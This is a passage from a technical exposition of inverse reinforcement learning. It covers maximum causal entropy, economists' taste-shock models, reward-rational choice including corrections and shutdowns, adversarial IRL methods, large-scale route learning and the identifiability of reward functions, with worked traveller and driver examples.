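H = Σ E[−log π(a | s)]

The sum runs over time steps, and π(a | s) is the policy. Maximising H subject to the feature constraints gives the *soft Bellman equations*, shown here with a discount factor (Ziebart and colleagues used a fixed number of steps without discounting):

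Q(s, a) = w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first equation is the usual one for the value of an action. The second replaces the value of the best action with a "soft" maximum, which is slightly higher because it includes the entropy of the choices still to come. With actions worth −14 and −20, the soft maximum is −13.998, almost the same as the ordinary maximum of −14. With two actions worth −14 each, it is −13.3.

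The weights w are still unknown. To find them, the observer increases the log-likelihood of the record, whose gradient has a simple form:

gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals under the current weights

This leads to the following algorithm:

1. Start with any weights.
2. Work backwards from the last step, using the soft Bellman equations to compute the policy.
3. Work forwards from the first step to compute how often that policy visits each state, and from this the expected feature totals.
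4. Adjust each weight in proportion to the observed total minus the expected total.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the totals match.

If the observer starts with v = 0.20 for the traveller, the model predicts an average journey of 28.8 minutes, but the traveller averaged 27.5. The traveller evidently cares more about time than the current weight implies, so the algorithm raises v. It stops at 0.29, where the predicted average is also 27.5 minutes. Matching features with maximum entropy and maximising the likelihood of a Boltzmann chooser therefore give the same answer. Rawat and Rust note that this also holds for the sequential version. The problem is convex, so different starting weights lead to the same fit.

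Maximizing entropy can be justified without relying on psychology. Suppose someone must predict the agent's actions knowing only the feature totals and how the environment works, and loses −log p when an action they gave probability p occurs. Ziebart and colleagues prove that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case expected loss over all behaviour with those totals. *Maximum causal entropy* IRL is thus a derived algorithm in a somewhat unusual sense, since its model of choice is itself derived from a guarantee about prediction. The guarantee does not establish whether w describes what the agent wants.

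Maximum causal entropy differs from the 2008 method when outcomes are random. The 2008 method uses the entropy of whole paths, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the agent's choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the environment's part "bonus entropy" and warns that it can draw a learned policy towards unpredictable states.

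The effect can be large. Suppose one road leads for certain to a junction worth −10, and another leads with equal chances to a junction worth −5 or one worth −15. Both roads are worth −10 on average, so the causal version makes them equally likely. The 2008 approximation averages the exponentials of the values, which gives the uncertain road an effective value of −5.7, and predicts that drivers take it 99% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues assumed in 2008 that randomness has little effect on behaviour. The two versions coincide where outcomes are certain.

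Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested maximum causal entropy inference on a simulated helicopter. They inferred a cost function from five imperfect attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made behaviour with the demonstrated features optimal. The best controller for the cost function inferred by maximum causal entropy hovered better than the demonstrations under the true cost function. In this kind of problem, with quadratic costs, such a controller can never do worse than the demonstrations on average.

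### Taste shocks in economics

Economists had reached the same formula decades earlier from a different starting point. In Daniel McFadden's 1973 model, people always choose the option with the highest utility, but the analyst cannot observe part of that utility. Economists call this hidden part a *taste shock*. On the fourth morning, for example, the traveller may have been late for a meeting, which made the faster route worth more than usual.

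Suppose the total utility of option a is Q(a) + ε(a), where the shocks ε are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, for which P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). The best option's total is below x only if every option's total is below x, so we can multiply the separate probabilities:

P(best total ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x) × Σ exp(Q(a)))

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σ exp(Q(a)). The expected total of the best option is therefore the soft maximum, log Σ exp(Q(a)), plus a constant. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the full proof, which also shows that option a is the best with probability exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)).

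John Rust extended the model to choices over time in 1987. He assumed that the shocks add to the reward and that, given the current state, new shocks are independent of past ones. The expected value of the next state is then a soft maximum at every step, which yields the soft Bellman equations with 1/β as the scale of the shocks. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the model reduces to McFadden's if γ is 0, because the agent then ignores the future.

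Transport researchers use a version called recursive logit to model drivers choosing one road after another. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) connects it to Rust's model and maximum-entropy IRL through the same soft policy. It also notes that the simple formula for the probability of a whole route does not apply unchanged if the model includes discounting or random transitions.

### Mistakes, tastes or ignorance

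The same formula can have different meanings. In Bayesian IRL, a low-value action is a mistake. In the economists' model, the action was the best one for reasons the analyst cannot see. In Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's derivation, the probabilities express what the observer can predict from the features, regardless of how the agent made its choice.

Some machine-learning work treats the entropy of an agent's choices as part of what the agent wants, which implies that people like being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would care about this entropy. They mention a more plausible account by Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of gathering information before choosing, but that account covers only one-off choices.

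*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the rule another way, from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. It assumes that a person falls short of the best option by a fixed average amount, and chooses the distribution with the highest entropy that has this shortfall. The result is again the Boltzmann rule, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. At v = 0.29, the traveller falls short by $1.10 on a quarter of mornings, an average of about 27 cents a morning. The derivation explains why someone who knows only the average shortfall might use the rule, but it is not evidence that people's errors follow it.

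These readings can lead to opposite advice. Suppose the city considers closing route B, with β = 1 and v = 0.29 under both readings. If the traveller's toll trip was a mistake, closing the route would save the traveller 27 cents a morning on average. If the trip reflected a taste shock, the traveller would lose a useful option. The loss is the soft maximum of both routes minus the utility of A alone, which is ln(4/3), or about 29 cents a morning. Its closeness to v, the value of a minute, is a coincidence. The four mornings fit both readings equally well, so the city would need other evidence, such as the traveller's own explanation.

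### Branching paths

Bayesian IRL and the soft models agree about one-off choices but can differ about sequences. Ziebart and colleagues gave an example in 2008 in which a driver has three equally good paths to a destination. At the first junction, one road leads directly there and the other later forks into two paths.

Bayesian IRL uses ordinary Q-values, which depend only on the best continuation. The two roads at the first junction have the same value, so each has a probability of 50%. The direct path therefore has a probability of 50%, and the two forked paths have 25% each. With soft values, the road that forks has a value higher by log 2 because it offers two good continuations. Its probability rises to two thirds, and each of the three paths has a probability of one third.

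The first pattern, known as *label bias*, favours paths with fewer branches and can distort the inferred rewards. If drivers use the three paths equally often, an observer with ordinary Q-values expects half of them to take the direct path but sees only a third do so. With β = 1, the observer would conclude that the direct path is worth 0.69 less than the others, although all three are equally good. The predictions can also change when the driver makes the same trip in reverse, because the fork may then come at a different point.

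Whether this is an error depends on how people choose. If the two forked paths differ only in which side of a small park they pass, many drivers would see a choice between two roads, and 50/25/25 would be the better prediction. The maximum-entropy model treats the two paths as fully separate options, however much they overlap. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) consider the classical model limited in how it captures network structure, and propose a more general family of models in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

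### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

The earlier comparison of methods on taxi routes also included the Boltzmann rule with ordinary Q-values. Ziebart and colleagues collected location data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. They assumed all drivers shared the same feature weights, learned these weights from a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the remaining trips from their start and end points.

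| Method | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule with ordinary Q-values | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

In the best result, the model correctly predicted an average of nearly 80% of a route's distance. Rawat and Rust describe this as predicting nearly 80% of paths correctly, but the model predicted at least 90% of the route on only 53% of trips.

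Replacing margins with the Boltzmann rule using ordinary Q-values raised matched distance by 2.0 percentage points, and applying the rule to whole paths instead raised it by another 1.5. The models of noisy choice can also estimate quantities that maximum margin planning cannot, such as the probability that a driver will use a particular street. The study is nearly two decades old and covers one group of professional drivers in one city. It measured how well each method predicted routes, and nobody asked the drivers whether the inferred weights matched their preferences.

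### Corrections, comparisons and shutdowns as choices

People reveal preferences in many ways besides performing a task themselves. They push a robot's arm aside, say which of two results they like better, or switch the machine off. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as noisy choices, which they call *reward-rational choices*. The observer has to specify two things: the set of options C from which the person chose, and a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The likelihood is then the Boltzmann rule again:

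P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all options c′ in C, and r scores a whole course of behaviour.

In the simplest case, a comparison, the options are the two courses of behaviour that the person sees, and each stands for itself. Suppose we ask the traveller whether saving ten minutes would be worth $3, and they say yes. With β still at 1, the probability of this answer is 0.27 if v is 0.20 and 0.95 if v is 0.60. Multiplying these into the earlier result lowers the posterior probability that v is 0.20 from 0.98 to 0.94. Someone using a margin rule and a separate rule for survey answers would have to invent a way to weigh one against the other.

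For a correction, the options are all the pushes that the person could have given the robot's arm. Because a push at one moment gives little information about the rest of the movement, the grounding function smoothly bends the robot's planned path through the corrected position, keeping the start and end fixed. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop, the observer compares the bent path with those that other pushes would have produced, and infers that the person probably values distance from the laptop.

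Switching a robot off gives information about a person's preferences because the person could have done nothing instead. The observer treats doing nothing as choosing to have the robot complete its plan, and switching it off as choosing to have it stay where it is until the end of the task. Suppose the observer thinks the rest of the plan is equally likely to be worth 2 more or 2 less than stopping. With β = 1, a person would switch the robot off with probability 0.88 if the plan is bad and 0.12 if it is good. After a shutdown, the observer should therefore be 88% confident that the plan was bad. The robot can use this to avoid similar plans in future, whereas a simpler design would only stop.

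The same approach helps avoid overly literal readings of instructions and feedback. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. In experiments, people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one.

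If the signals are independent given the reward function, the observer can multiply their likelihoods, with a separate β for each type. Jeon and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons on simulated 25-by-25 grids with three unknown weights, averaging over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed down the possibilities quickly at first and then added little, while comparisons were slower but more precise in the end. A method that could ask for either did better than demonstrations alone and needed fewer rounds than comparisons alone. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment did not test how well the combination works with noisy answers.

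If people are perfectly rational, β is infinite and each choice implies an inequality constraint, that the chosen option is at least as good as every alternative. Ng and Russell started from constraints of this kind. A finite β softens them, so a choice that is suboptimal under a reward function makes that function less likely without ruling it out.

The observer still has to guess which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. In the shutdown example, leaving the robot on is evidence that its plan is good only if the person was watching. If she was in another room, she made no choice, and the observer would become 88% confident in the plan without justification. The observer may also leave out options the person had. A person who switches a robot off could perhaps have corrected it or told it what to do, and her choosing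 not to suggests that the problem was serious.

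## Approximations for problems too large to solve exactly

Bayesian and maximum-entropy inference are slow on large problems because the value of each action depends on the reward function, so the observer has to solve the MDP again for each one it considers.

With |S| states and |A| actions, one pass through the Bellman equation takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, and a solution can take many passes. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables, a problem that Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Ten variables with 20 possible values each give about ten trillion states. Road networks are easier because each road leads to only a few others, but each destination requires a separate MDP.

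When the exact calculation implied by a model of choice is too large to carry out, the model does not determine which errors to accept in an approximation. Researchers decide this by judgement and trial, so even methods that start from an explicit model use rules of thumb.

### Sampling behaviour instead of solving the MDP

Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) adapts maximum-entropy inference to continuous movement. As Rawat and Rust explain, it uses a neural network as the reward function, so nobody has to pick the features by hand. It estimates the expected totals from sampled behaviour and runs only a few rounds of policy improvement after each change to the reward function.

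The samples therefore come from a policy that does not yet fit the current reward function. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each sample by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the sampling policy. Suppose the current estimate for the traveller is v = 0.29, so the model predicts route A on 75% of mornings, but the sampling policy takes each route half the time. Each sample of A gets a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each sample of B gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The weighted average journey is 0.5 × 1.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 27.5 minutes, the same as the average under the model.

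The correction works badly if the sampling policy rarely does what the model predicts. If the policy takes B on only 1% of mornings, a batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no trip on B. Such a batch would give an estimated average of 30 minutes, and the observer would raise v although it was already right. Improving the policy further reduces this risk, but the model of choice does not determine how many rounds are enough. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that neural-network methods of this type had needed "tricks such as domain-specific regularization".

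### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) trains two networks together, a policy and a *discriminator*. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the expert rather than the policy. A reinforcement learning step then changes the policy to raise this estimate for the policy's own behaviour. GAIL does not require the transition probabilities, because the program only has to run the policy and record what happens.

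Let d_E(s, a) be how often the expert takes action a in state s, and d_π(s, a) how often the policy does, with later steps discounted. The best discriminator maximises d_E log D + d_π log(1 − D) for each state and action. Setting the derivative to zero gives

D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

If the policy takes each of the traveller's routes half the time, D is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 for route A and 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33 for route B. The policy therefore shifts towards A. Once it takes A on 75% of mornings, D is 0.5 for both routes.

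The finished discriminator therefore gives everything the same score, so it is unsuitable as a reward function, as Fu and colleagues point out. Like Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, GAIL reproduces behaviour without identifying the preferences behind it.

### Separating the reward from the environment

Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL (AIRL) gives the discriminator a form from which an observer can extract a reward function:

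D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here f is a score that the network learns, and π(a | s) is the probability of the action under the current policy. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record what it does.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the expert's record from the policy's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as the reward.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to f − log π(a | s). The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises f plus entropy, as in maximum-entropy inference. Training the networks against each other is a way to compute an answer defined by a stated model of choice.

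When the policy matches the expert, D is 0.5, which requires exp(f) = π(a | s). Under the soft Bellman equations, f is then Q(s, a) − V(s), the *advantage* of the action. The advantage depends on where each action leads as well as on what the agent likes. At the church, turning left was worth −14 and turning right −20, which gives f ≈ −0.002 for left and −6.002 for right. Suppose a diversion now sends drivers who turn left to a junction worth −30. By the driver's own reward function, left is now worth −5 + 0.9 × (−30) = −32, so she should turn right. A program that used f as its reward function would still turn left, because every junction has a value of zero under f.

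AIRL therefore splits the score into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward that the observer keeps. The rest is a shaping term, which leaves the best behaviour in a given environment unchanged, as the next section explains. If g equals the true reward and h equals V, then f is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which is exactly the advantage. Fu and colleagues prove that training to the optimum recovers this solution, up to constants, under these conditions:

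- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The true reward depends only on the state, and the observer restricts g in the same way.
- The environment links states in a way that allows the two parts of f to be told apart. For example, it is enough that the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

Rawat and Rust consider the conditions on outcomes and rewards unrealistic for most economic problems, because people's actions have costs. For instance, the toll the traveller pays depends on the route chosen. An observer can sometimes get around this by redefining the states, for example by treating each road segment as a state with its own toll and travel time. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people reading serialised fiction, where rewards depend on actions. A reader can always quit, and the researchers set the reward for quitting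 to zero, which gave them a reference point for separating the reward from the shaping term.

An early test of AIRL used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. After training, the researchers disabled two of its legs. Rawat and Rust report that the ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while AIRL's reward function allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait. AIRL had the advantage because its reward function still applied with two legs disabled, whereas GAIL had learned only a policy for the original body. The two methods did about equally well on tasks without such a change. The experiment is now nine years old, and its demonstrations came from a program trained on a known reward function, so it did not test whether AIRL can recover human preferences.

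### Adversarial training as statistics

Adversarial training can look ad hoc. Each network's target moves whenever the other network changes, and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) warns that methods such as GAIL can be unstable to train. It is also unclear why a classifier's failure should be good evidence about anyone's preferences.

Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020) answer part of this objection in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*. They generate synthetic data from an economic model with unknown parameters. They then train a discriminator to tell the synthetic data from the real data, and choose the parameters that make its best performance as poor as possible. For the traveller, the mornings generated by the Boltzmann model are hardest to distinguish from the real ones when the model predicts A 75% of the time. This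 gives v = 0.29, the same as maximum likelihood.

Kaji and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct and the discriminator is rich enough, the estimator is efficient, meaning that no standard alternative gives more precise estimates from the same data in large samples. If the model is wrong, the estimate still converges at the usual rate, with an error around its limit proportional to 1/√n for n observations. Rawat and Rust explain that this is because, in large samples, the method amounts to matching averages between real and simulated data, and the discriminator selects the most informative averages.

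If the model is wrong, however, the estimate settles on the parameters that fit best by the discriminator's standard, which may not describe what people want. The theorem also concerns the solution of the contest, which someone training GAIL or AIRL may not have reached when they stop. Generating synthetic data from a model of people who plan ahead generally requires solving that model for each set of parameters. Kaji and colleagues applied their method to elderly people's savings and found that the wish to leave a bequest matters across the wealth distribution.

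### Inferring values before rewards

Other researchers avoid repeated planning by searching over Q-values instead of reward functions. Planning turns rewards into Q-values, which is slow, but the reverse takes one subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For the driver's left turn this is −14 − 0.9 × (−10) = −5, the five minutes on the road.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) builds on this idea with an algorithm called GLADIUS. One neural network represents Q, and the algorithm adjusts it to make the recorded actions probable under the Boltzmann rule with soft values. This determines only the differences between the Q-values of the actions in each state, so the observer must also know the reward of one action in every state, the *anchor action*. GLADIUS adds a penalty if the Q-value of that action is inconsistent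 with its known reward and the values of later states.

The penalty is hard to compute without the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads with equal chances to a junction worth −5 or one worth −15. The average is −10, but each recorded trip has an outcome 5 above or 5 below it. With γ = 0.9, the average squared error is 0.81 × 25 ≈ 20 even if the Q-value is right, and more data will not reduce it. GLADIUS trains another network to predict the average value of the next state and uses its predictions to subtract this unavoidable error. The same network supplies the last term in the formula for the reward.

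Kang and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the true Q-values as data and training increase, if people choose as the model assumes and the network can represent the true values. They tested it on a standard simulated problem in which a manager decides when to replace bus engines. Mileage ranges from 1 to 20, and maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage. A new engine costs 5 and resets the mileage. The table gives the average percentage error in the inferred rewards. Each history covers 100 decisions. The exact method had an advantage because it was given the transition probabilities and the form of the reward function.

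| Bus histories | Exact maximum likelihood | GLADIUS | Copying actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 46.45 |

GLADIUS beats the exact method here largely because the test gives most weight to errors at low mileages, where buses spend most of their time. In one set of estimates, about 70% of the recorded maintenance decisions were at the lowest mileage, where GLADIUS was almost exactly right. At a mileage of 10, which never occurred in that record, GLADIUS was off by 6%, while the exact method was off by 1% everywhere. If engines became more expensive, managers would run buses to higher mileages, and the exact method's estimates would then be more useful.

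Kang and colleagues also added 100 irrelevant variables to the state, which gives about 10¹³⁰ possible states, too many for exact methods. With 1,000 histories, GLADIUS had an average error of 11%. The convergence proof does not cover this test. It requires a network that can adjust its output separately at every recorded state and action, which takes at least as many parameters as there are such pairs. Almost every recorded state in this test was unique, and the network had only two hidden layers of ten units each. The choices in all these tests came from simulated managers who followed the assumed model.

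### A posterior without sampling

GLADIUS returns a single reward function, whereas Q-based variational IRL (Bajgar and colleagues, August 2026) approximates the full Bayesian posterior over reward functions. It uses *variational inference*, which picks the closest match to the posterior from a convenient family of distributions instead of drawing samples.

A Gaussian family is convenient. For each state and action, a neural network gives the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value and determines how it correlates with the other Q-values. The correlations matter because an observer can learn only differences in value from choices, and so can be very unsure what two actions are worth but still confident that one is better.

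Bajgar and colleagues had to approximate in several places. The value of a state is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values. This maximum is not Gaussian even if the Q-values are, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian that has roughly the same mean and variance. The average of the Boltzmann rule over uncertain Q-values has no known exact formula, so they use an approximate one. In continuous problems, they compare the posterior with the prior only at sampled states.

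These approximations target a defined posterior, so researchers can measure their error wherever exact sampling is feasible. Bajgar and colleagues measured it on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. With their method, ranges meant to contain the true reward 90% of the time did so 90% of the time. The figure was 89% for a sampler that draws from the true posterior and 52% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values.

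On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100, policies based on the average inferred reward scored 71 with the new method, 75 with the sampler and −22 with AVRIL. The new method was less accurate about unlikely possibilities. When the researchers optimised policies for the worst 10% of cases, the new method's policies scored 50 in those cases and the sampler's scored 62.

The method also works from the screen images of two Atari games. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. Nobody can sample the true posterior for problems this large, so the accuracy of the method's uncertainty estimates remains untested. The estimates are also least reliable in situations the expert never visited, where an observer most needs them. Bajgar and colleagues therefore recommend training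 on additional behaviour that covers such situations.

### Routes in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with a road network of 200 million states. They kept a model of noisy choice but gave up several parts of the exact calculation:

- They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, so trips in one region had no influence on another.
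- They merged road segments that offer only one way onward. This changes nothing if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but it is an approximation for a neural network.
- They used soft values only for the next few turns and assumed the single best path after that, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly.

The algorithm reduces to earlier methods at certain values of H, the number of turns with soft values: maximum margin planning when H = 0, the Boltzmann rule with ordinary Q-values when H = 1, and maximum entropy over paths when H is unlimited. In tests in nine cities, the algorithm with H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all the nearby options and simplify what is farther away, but they did not test this explanation.

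Full maximum-entropy inference could also fail because it adds up the probabilities of all routes, including those that circle the block any number of times. If driving costs are close to zero, the number of longer routes grows faster than their individual probabilities fall, and the total becomes infinite. The researchers managed this by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping conditions. They also started every reward model from an existing one that combined travel time with hand-set penalties, such as those for U-turns and unpaved roads.

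The final worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing time on one graphics processor, spread over many machines. The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is the relative increase in the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the one the person took. For cars worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% with the hand-set penalties to 49.6%, an increase of 16%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds in the test cities, it rose from about 45% to 56%, an increase of 24%.

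The form of the reward function mattered more than which model of noisy choice was used. For cars in the test cities, the new algorithm matched 45.5% of trips when the reward was a weighted sum of features and 50.3% with the largest reward model. With that largest model, maximum entropy matched 50.1%, the Boltzmann rule with ordinary Q-values 49.9% and the margin method 46.8%.

Almost all of the 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual road segments, and some of them correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment. This improved the routes, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer that road. The trips used to measure success are also an imperfect record of preferences, because they came from people who had navigation switched on, some of whom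 were probably following Google's suggestions.

In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still knew of no larger published application of IRL. Barnes and colleagues' model assigns the same preferences to everyone in a region who uses the same kind of vehicle, so they had proposed inferring the preferences of individual travellers as a next step.

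## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many preferences

Even 110 million trips are not enough to infer everything about what drivers want, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would distinguish it from all others. Reward functions are often not identifiable, even if the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly and has the right behavioural model.

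### What a policy leaves open

Suppose that a single last stretch of road runs from each junction to the driver's destination, with a reward of −10 for the stretch she reaches by turning left at the church and −20 for the one she reaches by turning right. Turning left is then worth −5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14 and turning right is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so with β = 1 she almost always turns left.

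A second driver might find the right-hand road much more unpleasant, at −11, but its last stretch easier, at −10. For her, turning right is worth −11 + 0.9 × (−10) = −20, so she behaves exactly like the first driver. Anyone who turns right has to drive both stretches, so the choice at the church depends only on the discounted total of the two.

The Boltzmann rule shows how general this is. With β = 1, the log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is

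log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

As Rawat and Rust point out, a policy determines only the differences between action values in the same state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns that remain. A town with 100 junctions and three roads out of each has 300 unknown rewards. The policy gives three probabilities per junction, but they add up to 1, so it provides only 200 independent numbers. It leaves 100 unknowns undetermined, one per junction.

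The soft Bellman equations show where this freedom lies. They imply that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V is the only term on the right-hand side that the observer doesn't know. Cao and colleagues prove that any function of the state can take its place. However we assign one number to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has those numbers as its state values.

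These reward functions differ from one another by *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward for each step to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) and every later term appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on where the agent starts, so it cannot affect her choices. The second driver's reward function is the first driver's plus the terms produced by a potential of −10 at the right-hand junction and zero elsewhere.

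Even more preferences fit the behaviour of an agent who never errs. If the driver always turned left, any value below −14 for turning right would fit. But she occasionally turns right, and how often she does so shows that the gap between the two values is 6. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a similar result for people who compare two courses of behaviour. Noisy answers can contain more information than perfect ones, because the error rate shows how large the difference in value is. This holds only if the errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

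### When the roads change

An observer who only wants to drive well in the same town can ignore this ambiguity, because potential shaping does not change the best policy there. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study contain enough information for this purpose.

The two drivers can behave differently when the environment changes. Suppose the city builds a link that takes cars turning right to the left-hand junction, from which the last stretch is worth −10. For the first driver, turning right is now worth −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11, which beats −14, so she turns right 95% of the time. For the second driver, it is worth −11 + 0.9 × (−10) = −20, so she still almost always turns left. An observer who had seen only the old trips could not have predicted which way a driver would turn.

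Potential shaping leaves predictions unchanged in any environment if the observer updates the shaping term when the roads change. The second driver's reward for turning right includes an extra 0.9 × (−10) = −9 for arriving at the old junction. If the observer knew that, they would remove the −9 when the link opened, and the prediction would match the one for the first driver. But the observer cannot tell from the old trips whether the −9 comes from shaping or from a real dislike of the road.

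Observed behaviour also cannot fully determine rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose a road leads to a bridge nine times in ten and to a diversion otherwise, and driving it is worth −5 on average. Its reward could be −5 in both cases, or −4 with the bridge and −14 with the diversion. If the bridge closes and the road always leads to the diversion, driving it is worth −5 under the first version and −14 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever an action's transition probabilities change, then for any chosen value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state and action removes this problem, but it does not help with the new link.

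### A reward function that always fits

The simplest way to fill in the unknown values is to set them all to zero, which gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The log of the observed choice probabilities, log π, can itself be used as the reward function. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It always fits, because exponentiating log π returns the observed probabilities. These add up to 1 in each state, so the soft value of every state is log 1 = 0. This reward equals the advantage, which is also the score f in a fully trained AIRL discriminator. It is the true reward function after potential shaping, with V, the soft value under the true reward, as the potential.

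For the traveller, the estimator gives route A a reward of log 0.75 ≈ −0.29 and route B a reward of log 0.25 ≈ −1.39. These rewards reproduce the 75/25 split exactly, but they don't include the toll or travel time, so they give no reason to expect a change if the toll fell to $2. The model with β = 1 and v ≈ 0.29 predicts that route A would then be worth $0.90 less than route B (2 − 2.9 = −0.9), and that the traveller would take A on about 29% of mornings.

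The observer can make this prediction without knowing the value of a minute, because travel times stay the same. An observer who assumes only that a dollar counts as one unit of utility can add 2 to the estimator's reward for B and also get 29%. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that some predictions are reliable even if the reward function is not identified. This is such a case because the observer knows how much the change adds to each option and nothing else changes.

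Predicting the effect of a faster road requires v. If route B took 15 minutes instead of 20, the model with v ≈ 0.29 predicts that the traveller would take A on 41% of mornings. But if the traveller also values the view on B at $1, the original choices imply v ≈ 0.19, and the prediction rises to 54%. Both versions fit the observed choices, and both predict that the traveller would take A on 29% of mornings at a $2 toll.

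### Ways to identify the reward function

The observer can identify the traveller's v only by assuming a formula with one unknown. Economists often make a similar assumption by limiting the reward function to a few parameters. This works if the data vary enough to determine each parameter, but omitting a feature, such as the view, can distort the estimates of the remaining parameters.

Another approach is to rely on an anchor action in each state, such as quitting, with its reward of zero, for the readers of serialised fiction. Nothing follows quitting, so its value is also zero, and the value of being at a given chapter is V = −log π(quit). Suppose 20% of readers quit before chapter 8 and 50% of the rest quit before chapter 9. Being at chapter 8 is then worth 1.61 and being at chapter 9 is worth 0.69. With γ = 0.9, the reward for reading chapter 8 is

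log 0.8 + 1.61 − 0.9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.76

Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If chapter 7 ends on a cliffhanger, quitting there may give a reader a reward of −1 because it is frustrating. Being at chapter 8 is then worth only 0.61, and the reward for reading it falls to −0.24. The same quitting rates would then describe people who don't enjoy the chapter but read it to find out what happens. Both versions fit the data perfectly, so collecting more data of this kind would never show that an anchor is wrong.

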